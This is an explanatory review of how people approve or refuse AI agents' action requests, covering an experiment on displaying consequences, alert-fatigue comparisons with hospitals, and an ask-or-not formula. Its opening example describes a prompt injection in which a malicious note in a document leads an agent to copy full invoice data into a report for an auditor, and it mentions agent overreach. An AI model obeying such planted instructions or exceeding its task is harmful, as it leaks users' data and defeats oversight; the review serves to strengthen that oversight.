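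An experiment that changed what a request displays provides better evidence on how to help users detect harmful requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step and to her own instructions.

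The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and showed each volunteer one of four designs. The last design contained the same facts as the log plus a sentence on the combined effect, for example, that the attachment came from the full invoice data. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
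|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement added about eight percentage points over the log, but after adjustment the plausible range was from a 20-point benefit to a 4-point loss. It also made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such malicious requests with either design.

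The volunteers were unpaid, saw far more malicious requests than real users would, and always got correct consequence statements. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce those statements detected 89% of violations. A user who gets a statement that omits the danger might be worse off than one who gets no statement.

The detection rate doesn't account for the harmless actions users refuse or the time they spend reading requests. Suppose users in the 200-action example performed as well as the volunteers who had the consequence statement. With 200 requests, they would stop 1.5 harmful actions but refuse about 28 harmless ones, and at 33 seconds per request they would spend nearly two hours reading. With ten requests, they would stop 1.2 harmful actions, refuse about one harmless one and spend five and a half minutes reading. Few people would read carefully for two hours,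 so a short list of requests may be necessary for a high detection rate, though it doesn't guarantee one.

### How far the evidence from hospitals and security centers carries over

Agents' approval requests have the same base-rate problem as clinical and security alerts. If one command in 100 is harmful and the agent asks about every command, only 1% of its requests will concern a harmful one, which is in the same range as the 0.4% of bedside monitor alarms that called for action.

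Approval requests are also repetitive in the way alerts are. They tend to look alike, and approving one usually does no harm. The closest parallel is an app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which students became much more willing to install risky apps even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. An agent that asks only a few times a day may therefore still train people to click through its requests.

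The comparison is weaker when it comes to expertise. Doctors know their patients, but someone who asks an agent to organize her files may be unable to read the command it wants to run. Experts can also start out performing much better and decline less. According to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), radiologists' detection rate in breast screening fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

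Asking selectively would be the wrong policy if users of agents behaved like these radiologists. If the share of harmful actions they caught fell steadily from 78% to 66% over a session of 100 actions, a user who saw every action would stop 72% of the harmful ones. A user who saw only ten actions, chosen to include 80% of the harmful ones, would stop about 62%. The advice to ask less often therefore depends on attention declining steeply, as it did among Anthropic's testers. The testers are probably the better guide for approval requests, because radiologists have years of training and read scans as their main task. However, a team of specialists who review an agent's work full-time might be closer to the radiologists.

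The comparison with doctors is weakest on who started the action. A doctor who overrides a drug alert is going ahead with her own order, while a user who approves a request is accepting the agent's choice. A hospital's 90% override rate therefore can't be used to predict how often users should approve requests. Security analysts also judge actions they didn't start, but investigating is their job, whereas the user wants her task finished.

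Differences in stakes could affect the comparison between clinicians and agent users in either direction. A clinician's mistake can injure someone else and end the clinician's career, while a user's mistake may lose only an hour's work or may delete a company's database. No study described here has tested the same people on both low-stakes and high-stakes requests from an agent.

In two tests, one in each setting, reducing the number of alerts or requests did not make people respond better to the rest. When the hospital in Baltimore switched off many of its drug interaction alerts, doctors did not accept more of the duplicate and allergy alerts that it left on. When Yan's automated reviewer removed eight harmless requests, participants did not block more of the overreach that remained. Both tests were short and imperfect, but neither supports the assumption that people become attentive again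 as soon as they get fewer requests. The calculation with ten requests depends on that assumption, so its figure of 0.27 harmful actions may be too low for users already in the habit of approving.

### Practical rules

The most widely recommended rule is to save approval requests for actions that would do serious or irreversible harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval before high-impact actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Neither is an experiment. The case for the rule is mainly arithmetic, and adding the detection rate to Horvitz's rule for interruptions makes it explicit:

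ask if p × L × d > t

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the user's time lost if it is, d is the detection rate, and t is the user's time spent on the request. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 40 hours of work, for an expected loss of 2.4 minutes. At a detection rate of 17%, a request prevents about 24 seconds of expected loss, so it isn't worth 33 seconds of reading. At 60%, it prevents 86 seconds and is clearly worthwhile. If the user could undo the damage in two minutes, a request at 60% detection would be worth making only if the action had at least about a 46% chance of being harmful.

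The formula leaves out two reasons to ask less often. Users sometimes refuse actions they should approve, and each request can reduce their attention to later ones. For easily reversed actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel or a way to undo the action afterward.

A list of irreversible actions will still miss some dangers, because a command's wording may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) illustrates this with pairs of tasks that share the same request and command, but one runs a harmful tool and the other a harmless one. Its proposed system runs each command first and bases the approval decision on the observed effects. In the paper's tests, it blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks in these pairs. This approach can raise s, the share of harmful actions that trigger a request, but only if the system can contain or reverse the effects until someone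 decides.

Agents should also ask at natural breaks where they can. Experiments on interrupting ordinary computer tasks support this, and Zhou and colleagues found that an early check on a long task can save time. None of these experiments measured whether people stop harmful actions more often when asked at a break, so the safety benefit is inferred by analogy. While waiting for a break, an agent has to hold the action back, but it can continue with other parts of the task.

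Each request should state the consequence of the action and the instruction it might conflict with. Hossain and colleagues provide direct experimental evidence for showing more than a short description, but the evidence that a summary works better than a complete log is weaker. A summary should also let the user check the facts behind it, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display can make people more confident in wrong answers.

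Finally, a team can measure its own detection rate by planting harmless test cases, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. People's own impressions are a poor substitute. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, several AI users said it took something going wrong for them to notice that they had stopped checking the AI's work.

Planted cases are a well-established way to measure detection, but the evidence that they improve it is indirect. It comes from the visual search experiments with bursts of common targets and from the programmers who did better after seeing their earlier results. Nobody has yet reported a trial of planted approval requests with feedback in everyday work.

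The tests have to be rare. If people come to expect them, or see them much more often than real dangers, they will catch a larger share of planted cases than of real ones, and the measured rate will be too high. But rare tests take a long time to produce a reliable figure. A team that planted 50 cases and stopped eight would measure a detection rate of 16%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. In the example of the 40 hours of work, the request would be worth the 33 seconds it takes at the top of that range, but not at the bottom.
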